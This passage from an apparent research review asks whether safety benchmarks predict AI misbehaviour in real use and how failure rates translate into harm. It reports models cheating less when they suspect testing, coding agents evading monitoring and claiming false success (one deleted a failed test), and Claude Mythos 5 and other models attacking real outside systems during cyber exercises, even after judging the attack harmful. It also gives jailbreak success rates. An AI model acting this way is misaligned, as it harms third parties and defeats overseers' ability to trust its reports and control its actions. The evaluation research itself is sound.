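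Some evidence supports the first possibility. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

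With the extra line, the newer model appears to cheat almost eight times less often than the older one, but the difference is less than twofold without it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws in its scoring, though it cheated on almost none of the other tempting tasks. The author spent a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative, and the effect of the extra line was measured on only one task.

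OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models behaved worse in tests than in similar situations in real use. A developer who relied on those tests alone would have underestimated how well the agents behaved.

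Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the model. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

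This could explain why the evidence on evaluation awareness is mixed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated cybersecurity exercises, models generally held back when they suspected they were being tested on alignment, or whether they act as intended. But Mythos 5 often justified continuing an attack by stating that its targets were simulated. Evaluation awareness can therefore raise or lower a safety score.

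The effect also differs between models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) located internal activity associated with test awareness in several open-weight models, then strengthened or weakened it directly. This significantly changed the models' performance on safety tasks, but not in the same way for each model. So adjusting every model's score by the same amount would not correct a benchmark for evaluation awareness.

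### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid all three weaknesses with a method they call deployment simulation, which replaces invented prompts with the openings of real conversations. For example, a ChatGPT user might spend ten messages discussing marketing with GPT-5.2 and then ask for an email that pretends to come from a bank. OpenAI wants to know how its next model, GPT-5.4, would respond to that request.

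1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic, after removing identifying information. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete everything after it. In the example, they keep the marketing discussion and the request for the email, but not GPT-5.2's answer.
2. The new model writes the next reply. It sees the same history that the old model saw, including the old model's earlier replies.
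3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Researchers add any important ones to their list.
4. For each behaviour on the list, the researchers fix the instructions for an LLM judge, which then grades the replies. The share that shows the behaviour becomes the forecast, and the researchers freeze it.
5. After the release, the same judge grades a sample of the new model's real conversations. The researchers check whether they missed any new behaviour, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast was.

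For rare behaviours the forecast needs a small correction. If K of N simulated replies show a behaviour, the forecast is

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

A behaviour that never appears in 100,000 replies gets a forecast of about 0.5 per 100,000 instead of zero, because zero would imply that the behaviour is impossible.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, which were either types of forbidden content, such as hate or sexual content, or actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use.

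The simulation did make evaluation awareness less of a problem. Rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones on all three measures in the table above.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's standard Challenging Prompts cover only the forbidden-content behaviours, so we can compare them with deployment simulation in only 27 cases (nine types of content across three changes of model). In 13 of these cases, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). The table shows four of the 13 cases.

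| Content and change of model | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Simulation, per 100,000 replies | Unsafe answers to Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 37.9 → 27.6 | 15.9% → 2.1% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

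The extremism row explains much of the difference. No model gave an unsafe answer to any extremism prompt, so that test predicted no change in all three comparisons, and the study counted each prediction as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the standard tests score 7 out of 10. It is fair to count these cases, because a test that no model fails is a poor forecasting tool, but even thirteen cases is a small sample.

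The 92% covers only rates that changed by a factor of 1.5. Nobody knows before a release which rates those will be, so a developer has to act on all the forecasts, including those for rates that hardly move. Across all 27 cases, the simulation got the direction of change right in 20 (74%) and the Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%).

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. But some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so any method that can tell common behaviours from rare ones will get a high correlation. Developers mostly want to know whether the new model will be better or worse than the old one, which is harder to predict.

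The simplest forecast is that each behaviour will stay at the previous model's rate. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation method would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but it did not. They measured error by log-loss, as in the HarmBench audit, so lower is better. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was not lower (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test). For harassment, for example, it forecast 36.5 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 63.4. GPT-5.2's rate of 56.0 would have been a much better forecast.

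Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so GPT-5.2's rates were hard to improve on as forecasts. When they measured error as a ratio between forecast and actual rates, the simulation was more accurate than the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is therefore more useful for a model that differs a lot from the last one, although a developer can't be sure in advance which models those are.

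The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2, about 21 times as high. To test whether old conversations were causing the errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. Most of the large errors remained, so they must have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real ChatGPT, including its tools. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed one likely cause, a difference in the software that generated the replies.

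Tools are harder to simulate than conversation, because a command's result depends on files and websites that may have changed. The team tested a partial solution on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using its coding agent, Codex. A second model simulated the tools, with access to the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only network services. When another model tried to identify the real record in a pair, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. But a simulated record can look real and still give the wrong misbehaviour rate, so forecasts still have to be checked against actual use.

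### How far does the OpenAI study go?

Developers rarely publish forecasts that failed, as this one did. The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, it registered new forecasts from an improved simulation. It later corrected two data errors, and both corrections made the method look worse. In the final analysis, the simulation's forecasts are better than estimates derived from the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The forecasts from before the release were not significantly better than either alternative.

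OpenAI designed the method, ran it on its own models and checked it against private data, so outsiders can't repeat the main result. The sample leaves out business customers, software that calls the models directly, Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who did not allow OpenAI to use their data. It could therefore miss requests like the fake bank email, since someone running large-scale fraud might well use one of the excluded routes.

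The same LLM judge graded both the simulated and the real replies. This makes the comparison consistent, but it also hides the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses politely worded scams, it will do so both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. A close match therefore shows only that the simulation reproduced the judge's verdicts on real traffic, and those verdicts may be wrong.

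Sampling conversations mostly fails to detect rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The automated audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, but that behaviour was fairly common, and it is the only new one the team could use to test the audit.

Most importantly, this study measures misbehaviour as graded by the judge, not the harm that results. A reply containing a fake bank email counts once whether the user deletes it or sends it to a million people.

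### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

People outside the AI companies can't sample private conversations, but they can use public ones. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the WildChat research project offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and collected a million conversations from users who agreed to share them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether these old conversations could replace recent ones. They took openings from about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write the next reply, graded the replies for misaligned behavior, and compared the resulting rates with the models' actual rates in ChatGPT.

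For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by a factor of about three or less on average. Across all five models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, and the correlation was 0.65. Williams and colleagues ran their own test with the same public data and found an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Forecasts from the public data also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. This accuracy is enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not much help for choosing between two similar models.

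Sheahan and Carroll associate six of the behaviours with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work that isn't finished. The forecast errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest. A few enormous misses probably account for that figure, since the average error for the whole group of misaligned actions, which includes all six, was only 3.6-fold by another calculation in the same post. Larger errors for these behaviours are unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and people in 2023 weren't asking chatbots to work through long tasks with tools.

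Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers. The models answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in long invented conversations about serious risks such as deception or undermining oversight. The two methods ranked the 11 models in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and agreement on 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

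The agreement is surprising because the two tests have so little in common. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Everyday conversations may reveal a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as invented facts, poor judgement about when to refuse, or failure to follow instructions. In that case, the agreement shows only that both tests measure general quality, and a model with a good Petri score could still fail in the rare situations that Petri was built to test.

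The rankings may also agree partly because newer models do better on both tests, which could happen even if the tests measure different things. Sheahan and Carroll also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching to another judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI. For the other companies' models, the study compares only one test with another, so it contains no evidence about how those models behave in use.

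Outsiders can sometimes measure directly how models behave after release. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organisation Transluce analysed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions, and of agents overstating their success in around 2%. In one session an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. If figures like these were collected separately for each model, researchers could test whether benchmark scores predict them.

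### What had tests indicated before the 2026 incidents?

In the summer of 2026, AI companies and a government institute disclosed that models had entered or acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and noted that OpenAI had disclosed an incident nine days earlier. A wider search found a fourth Anthropic incident. In each of the four, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and it attacked the systems of organisations unconnected to the exercise.

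The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate case from its own tests, in which it had connected the models to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive conditions with some safety filters switched off. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* lists 19 such actions in AISI's tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

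The four incidents happened during hacking exercises, not ordinary use, and the models lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic concluded in its September assessment that its standard filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. The incidents are still relevant to prediction because the models faced real targets and Anthropic had run safety audits on the same models.

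The audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Mythos 5 had scored about as well as its predecessor, Mythos Preview. During its development, Anthropic trained one version with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another version without them. The version without them did slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, so it was too weak to act on. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

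Narrow test coverage accounts for much of this failure. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted area and contained conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real. The runs in the four incidents also lasted about 10 to 34 hours, far longer than a typical test conversation.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. So a test aimed at the right situation can detect the problem, but this one was run after the incidents and didn't predict them. Its percentages also don't transfer to real use, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models took severely harmful actions only after stating that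 something about the situation was fake, which was true in the simulation.

A second test, built afterwards, ranked the models differently. It measured biased reasoning, such as explaining away evidence that a target is real, on a scale where 10 is worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while several older models did worse, with averages of up to 5.9. One of them was Opus 4.6, even though it took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise, in only 21% of runs.

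Scores can also mislead because a model may say an action is out of bounds and still take it. In AISI's follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment before Mythos 5 acted against a real software developer, and added increasing evidence that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the situation. As the evidence increased, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 pieces of added evidence. When the researchers also explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

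Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. Still, the result is a problem for benchmarks that ask a model to judge whether an action is safe, because a model can correctly judge an action to be harmful and then take it anyway.

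Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had also passed its first check, a 24-hour review by Anthropic before wider use inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic was most worried about long tasks on networked computers, which were hard to test in so short a time.

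We can't tell from these cases how often good scores mislead, because nobody investigates the models that scored well and then caused no trouble. In a wider search of about 481 million records, Anthropic found nothing else as severe as the four incidents, though in most of those records the model probably had no way to reach an outside system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and cites the incidents as the reason for the company's greater uncertainty.

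Similar misbehaviour also had very different consequences. AISI (2026) states that its incident caused no real-world harm, although Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person into accepting malicious code. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records.

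## How can a failure rate be turned into an estimate of harm?

To get from a failure rate to harm, we also need to know how often people make dangerous requests, what they do with the answers, and how bad the results are. Risk analysts usually multiply such quantities. For example, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the product of three things: how often a chain of events towards harm begins, the probability that the chain completes, and the size of the harm. For a chatbot's answers, the same idea gives:

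Expected harm = the sum, over all categories of request, of (number of requests × failure rate × chance that the answer is used × added chance of harm × severity)

| Term | For the fake bank email | Where a number could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | How many times a year people ask for one | Developers' private records or public samples of conversations |
| Failure rate | Share of those requests for which the model writes the email | A benchmark, if its results carry over to real use |
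| Chance that the answer is used | Share of those emails that someone sends | Mostly guesswork |
| Added chance of harm | How much likelier a loss is than if the fraudster had managed without the model | Mostly guesswork, sometimes informed by uplift studies |
| Severity | Average loss when the fraud works | Records of losses, or value judgements where the harm isn't financial |

A refusal benchmark supplies only one of the five terms, the failure rate. Suppose people ask for a fake bank email 2,000 times a year and the model fails 5% of the time, producing 100 emails. Suppose also that fraudsters send half of them, each sent email adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a loss, and the average loss is $2,000. The expected harm is 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 × $2,000, or $2,000 a year. If each sent email added 20 percentage points instead, the expected harm would be $20,000 a year, with the same benchmark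 score. These figures are invented, but the added chance of harm can vary that much. It may be close to zero if people can get the same help elsewhere, which is why SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that strong safeguards on closed models achieve little while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when the terms are related. The formula overestimates harm if a model fails mostly on trivial requests, and may underestimate it if the model fails mostly for persistent users, because they are probably more likely to act on the answer.

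### How prevalence and severity change a ranking

Suppose a million conversations include 10 requests of a rare kind and 1,000 of a common kind. Two models have the same average failure rate on a benchmark that gives both kinds equal weight.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the rare kind | 1% | 3% |
| Failure rate on the common kind | 3% | 1% |
| Benchmark average | 2% | 2% |
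| Expected harmful answers | 0.1 + 30 = 30.1 | 0.3 + 10 = 10.3 |
| Expected harm if a rare failure is 1,000 times as severe | 100 + 30 = 130 | 300 + 10 = 310 |

Model B gives about a third as many harmful answers as model A, but model A does less harm once we account for severity. This assumes that people are equally likely to use both kinds of answer and that both add the same chance of harm. The order reverses when a rare failure is 100 times as severe as a common one, so a buyer who is sure that the true ratio is far above 100 can choose model A without knowing whether the ratio is 1,000 or 5,000.

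Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that few grade severity. They also tried the prevalence half of this calculation on real data. They took the refusal rates of 20 models on AIR 2024, a benchmark built from regulations and company policies, and multiplied each model's failure rate in a category by that category's share of WildChat conversations. The table shows the results for two models, with totals added.

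| Category | Share of WildChat | Refusal rate, Claude 3 Opus | Refusal rate, Llama 3 8B | Failures per 100,000, Opus | Failures per 100,000, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 90.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 91.0% | 82.2% | 13 | 25 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 79.3% | 136 | 164 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 1,850 | 1,174 |
| All four | | 85.1% (mean) | 82.9% (mean) | 2,000 | 1,368 |

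Contrary to what Yu and colleagues write, this weighting preserves the ranking of models only within each category, not for the total. Opus refuses more often in three of the four categories and has the higher mean, but its weighted total is almost 50% worse because sexual requests are much more common than the rest. Weighting by prevalence alone makes the score little more than a measure of how a model handles sexual content. Opus would rank higher if a self-harm failure counted more than about 160 times as much as any other failure, but people would disagree about whether to accept that weight.

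The method also assumes that test failure rates carry over to real use. For GPT-4o, it gives about 2,965 failures on sexual content per 100,000 queries, far above OpenAI's figures of 53 and 89 for real replies from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The later models may be better, and OpenAI's users and definitions differ from WildChat's, so we can't say how much of the gap is error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and say they aimed to show that prevalence matters, not to estimate risk precisely.

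Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. After weighting by severity and estimated use, they put the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. This estimate assumes that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude only 3%, a ratio of almost 20, so the estimated harm per conversation was about 1.4 times as high for Claude Sonnet 5. The total is useful to a health agency deciding which company to contact first, but the harm per conversation is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot for a child.

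### How much harm does one failure do?

Severity is easiest to estimate when the harm is financial, so Yu and colleagues worked through a case about copyright. They asked how much a platform with 1,000 daily users might have to pay each year because its chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, reproduces protected text:

3.65 million queries a year × 1% that are jailbreaks × 0.6% failure rate × 0.2% chance of legal action × $31,591 per case ≈ $14,000

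They round this to $10,000 because they only want the order of magnitude. The failure rate comes from HarmBench and the share of jailbreaks from WildChat. They estimate the chance of legal action by dividing the number of new federal copyright cases in a year (3,944) by the number of takedown notices sent to a public database (about two million).

One way to test the estimate is to leave out the last term. The other terms imply 0.44 legal cases a year, so a platform with 1,000 daily users would be sued, or have to pay, roughly every two years, which seems far too often. One likely reason is that copyright owners send takedown notices only for material they notice, and hardly anyone but the user sees a chatbot's answer. Yu and colleagues also had no data on how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so their calculation in effect assumes that all of them do. If the true share is one in a hundred,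 the estimate falls to $140. They point out that users can also ask for protected text without a jailbreak, which makes the estimate too low.

The figure of $31,591 is too low for this purpose because it is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to very large awards. For two awards of $1,000 and $1 million, the logarithmic average is about $31,600, but the ordinary average, which determines expected costs, is $500,500. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the spread that Yu and colleagues report implies an ordinary average of around $400,000, about 13 times their figure. So the estimate contains at least one error that makes it too high and another that makes it too low, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. It also measures the cost to the platform rather than the harm to authors.

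Most harms have no price, so someone has to judge how bad they are. Yu and colleagues argue that the people affected should have a say, and cite a study by Ali and colleagues in which groups rated the same chatbot answers differently. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than white participants did. A majority vote would hide such differences. The study is good evidence that people don't all agree on how severe a harm is. It doesn't show that any group's ratings predict harm better, because the participants rated text and nobody measured what happened to them afterwards. A practical response is to run the calculation with each group's ratings and see whether the decision changes.

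### What happens when people try again?

A failure rate usually describes a single attempt, but someone who meets a refusal can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes current per-attempt rates for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan sells this kind of testing, so it benefits if buyers worry about jailbreaks. It also keeps its test items private, so they stay out of training data but outsiders can't check them. The table applies the formula to the tracker's results for two models released in November 2026.

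| Test and model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 47% | 96% |
| Biological, GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |
| Chemical, Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |
| Chemical, GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |

On the chemical test, GPT-6.2 Astra is about four times as resistant as Gemini 4 Neon to a single attempt, but less than twice as resistant to 50 attempts. If the formula holds, a low failure rate per attempt can therefore make the risk from attackers who try many times seem lower than it is.

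The formula may not hold, because the attempts may not be independent. A rate of 6.2% could mean that every attempt has a 6.2% chance of success. It could also mean that 6.2% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case ten attempts at the same request are no better than one. Whenever the chance of success varies between requests or between people, the formula overestimates how often repetition works.

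Results from a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026 suggest that people differ a lot in how often their attempts succeed. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, about 1,260 each on average, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at least once, with an average of 133 successes each. If everyone had made 1,260 attempts with a 2.8% chance each time, practically all would have succeeded. Some of those who never succeeded probably gave up after a few tries, so skill may explain only part of the gap.

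The formula can also underestimate the danger. People learn from failed attempts, so the tenth may be more likely to succeed than the first. They also share what works, and a single method that defeats the safeguards for many kinds of request can make thousands of separate attempts almost certain to succeed. Developers can lower the chance of success by banning accounts and fixing weaknesses as they find them.

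Some testers therefore measure how much effort it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that its testers defeated the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but failed to defeat those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A dollar cost is easier than a failure rate to compare with what a criminal might be willing to spend.

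Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn effort into an estimate of annual harm. They consider novices who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and calculate

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of such projects a year, D is the expected damage if one succeeds, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all these people.

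In this model, safeguards work by slowing people down. Suppose a project requires 200 answers from the model and a novice can get ten a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after 20. Anyone who gives up after 40 days never reaches that chance. Skilled testers measure the extra time, and a separate test estimates how much time account bans add. Clymer and colleagues then subtract the risk that would exist without the AI system.

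Clymer and colleagues assume that projects are independent, and they admit that some of their assumptions are false. They simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards to see what would happen if a method of evasion were widely shared. In their example, the annual risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because dangerous projects take time, so a developer that responded within a month would be quick enough. The three months depend on the example values they chose, and experts would have to estimate the number of projects, the damage and people's patience. They call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

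### Are rough estimates better than none?

When data are missing, analysts usually ask experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, did this with Cybench, a benchmark that measures hacking skill rather than refusal. They gave cybersecurity experts a starting figure of a 25% chance that a criminal group without AI succeeds in creating malware, then asked how that chance would change if the group had a model that could solve Cybench tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts estimated 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

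Only seven experts answered every question. The researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question, and the remaining experts still disagreed widely. The starting figure may also have pulled their answers towards 25%. So a capability benchmark can inform an estimate of the added chance of harm, but only through the judgement of a few people who had about 15 minutes per question.

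*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine types of cyberattack. Nine experts gave estimates for one type, and language models playing the role of experts did so for the others. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. The language models' probabilities were similar to the human experts', but their quantities were often much lower. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

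Multiplication makes such disagreements worse. Suppose a benchmark gives the failure rate exactly, but each of the other four terms could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are unrelated, the product could typically be off by a factor of about nine in either direction. If the terms are all too high or all too low, it is off by a factor of 81. A report that gives the result as "$14,000 a year" hides this uncertainty, and a reader may trust that figure more than an honest statement that the harm is unknown.

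The best argument for rough estimates is that many decisions don't need a precise answer. When a buyer compares two models for the same users and the same kind of request, uncertain terms such as the number of requests and the severity are often roughly equal for both models, so they cancel out. When the comparison covers several kinds of request, a break-even point like the ratio of 100 above shows how wrong a guess would have to be to change the choice. Experts who disagree about the total can also see which term they disagree about.

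Some critics object that multiplying probabilities suits machines whose parts fail at random, whereas AI harms arise from interactions between models, people and institutions. Yu and colleagues reply that accidents in nuclear power and aviation arise from similar interactions, and that engineers in those fields still use such calculations to support decisions while accepting that they are incomplete. Even a correct expected value doesn't show how extreme the outcomes could be. A certain loss of 100 lives and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 have the same expected value, and Paté-Cornell (2025), a specialist in risk analysis, notes that an average is not enough for decision-makers who care most about extreme outcomes.

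Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage doesn't change, its makers have to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm fits almost any outcome. This advantage is still mostly theoretical for AI. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, there is little data on harm directly traceable to the use of AI systems, so nobody can yet check most of these estimates against what happened.

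## Why is it hard to measure the harm that a safeguard prevents?

Better records of AI-related harm would help analysts check estimates of how much harm a safeguard prevents, but no record can include a theft that never happened. If a model refuses to write a fake bank email and no customer loses money, the bank's records look the same whether the refusal prevented a theft or the person asking was only curious.

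### What is counterfactual harm?

Counterfactual harm is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without the model or safeguard in question. Statisticians express it with potential outcomes. Let H(1) be the harm in a given year if a safeguard is in place, and H(0) the harm in the same year if it isn't. Then

Harm prevented = H(0) − H(1)

In a given year, a safeguard is either in place or not, so we can observe that year's harm only with it or only without it. We have to estimate the other amount, usually from a different model, a different group of users or a different year.

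The estimate goes wrong if the comparison differs in more than the safeguard. Suppose 12 people a year commit fraud with a highly capable model that has a strong safeguard, and 30 would do so without it. A weaker model has no safeguard, but only 8 people a year use it for fraud. The safeguard prevents 18 frauds, yet the model that has it is involved in 4 more frauds than the model that doesn't:

Observed difference = harm prevented + difference that would exist anyway

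8 − 12 = (30 − 12) + (8 − 30)

−4 = 18 − 22

The last term is called selection bias. AI developers routinely create it by putting their strongest safeguards on the models that would be most useful to criminals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced Astra, the first model the company rates as "Critical" for hacking ability. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If criminals went on to do more damage with Astra than with Sol, that could reflect Astra's greater skill rather than a failure of its refusals.

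Totals also hide who gains and who loses. Suppose a filter reduces the number of people harmed from 10 to 6 per 1,000 users. It may have spared four people and affected nobody else. Or it may have spared eight and harmed four others, for instance by blocking an urgent question about a child who had swallowed bleach. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm in a way that separates these cases. In simplified notation:

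Harm = E[max(0, U₀ − U₁)]

Benefit = E[max(0, U₁ − U₀)]

U₁ is how well a person fares after the action, and U₀ is how well the same person would have fared after a default action. E is the average over the ways the default could have turned out, given what we know about the case. The "max" stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. If the default is no filter, the second filter benefits eight people and harms four. Even a perfect experiment would measure only the net benefit of four, so separating the benefit from the harm requires assumptions about how the filter affects each person.

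A rival definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. In its simplest form, an action harms people if they end up below that level and another available action would have left them better off. Suppose a chatbot writes a scam email that the fraudster could have copied from a website, and the chatbot's company could have warned the bank but didn't. If refusal is the default action, the answer did no harm under the default-action definition, because the victim would have lost the money anyway, but it did harm under the wellbeing definition, because a warning would have saved the money. The default-action definition fits refusal benchmarks better, because these benchmarks compare answering with refusing and don't test whether anyone warns the bank.

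### Compared with what?

The default also matters for judging how much risk a model adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define the marginal risk of a model whose weights anyone can download as the extra risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow.

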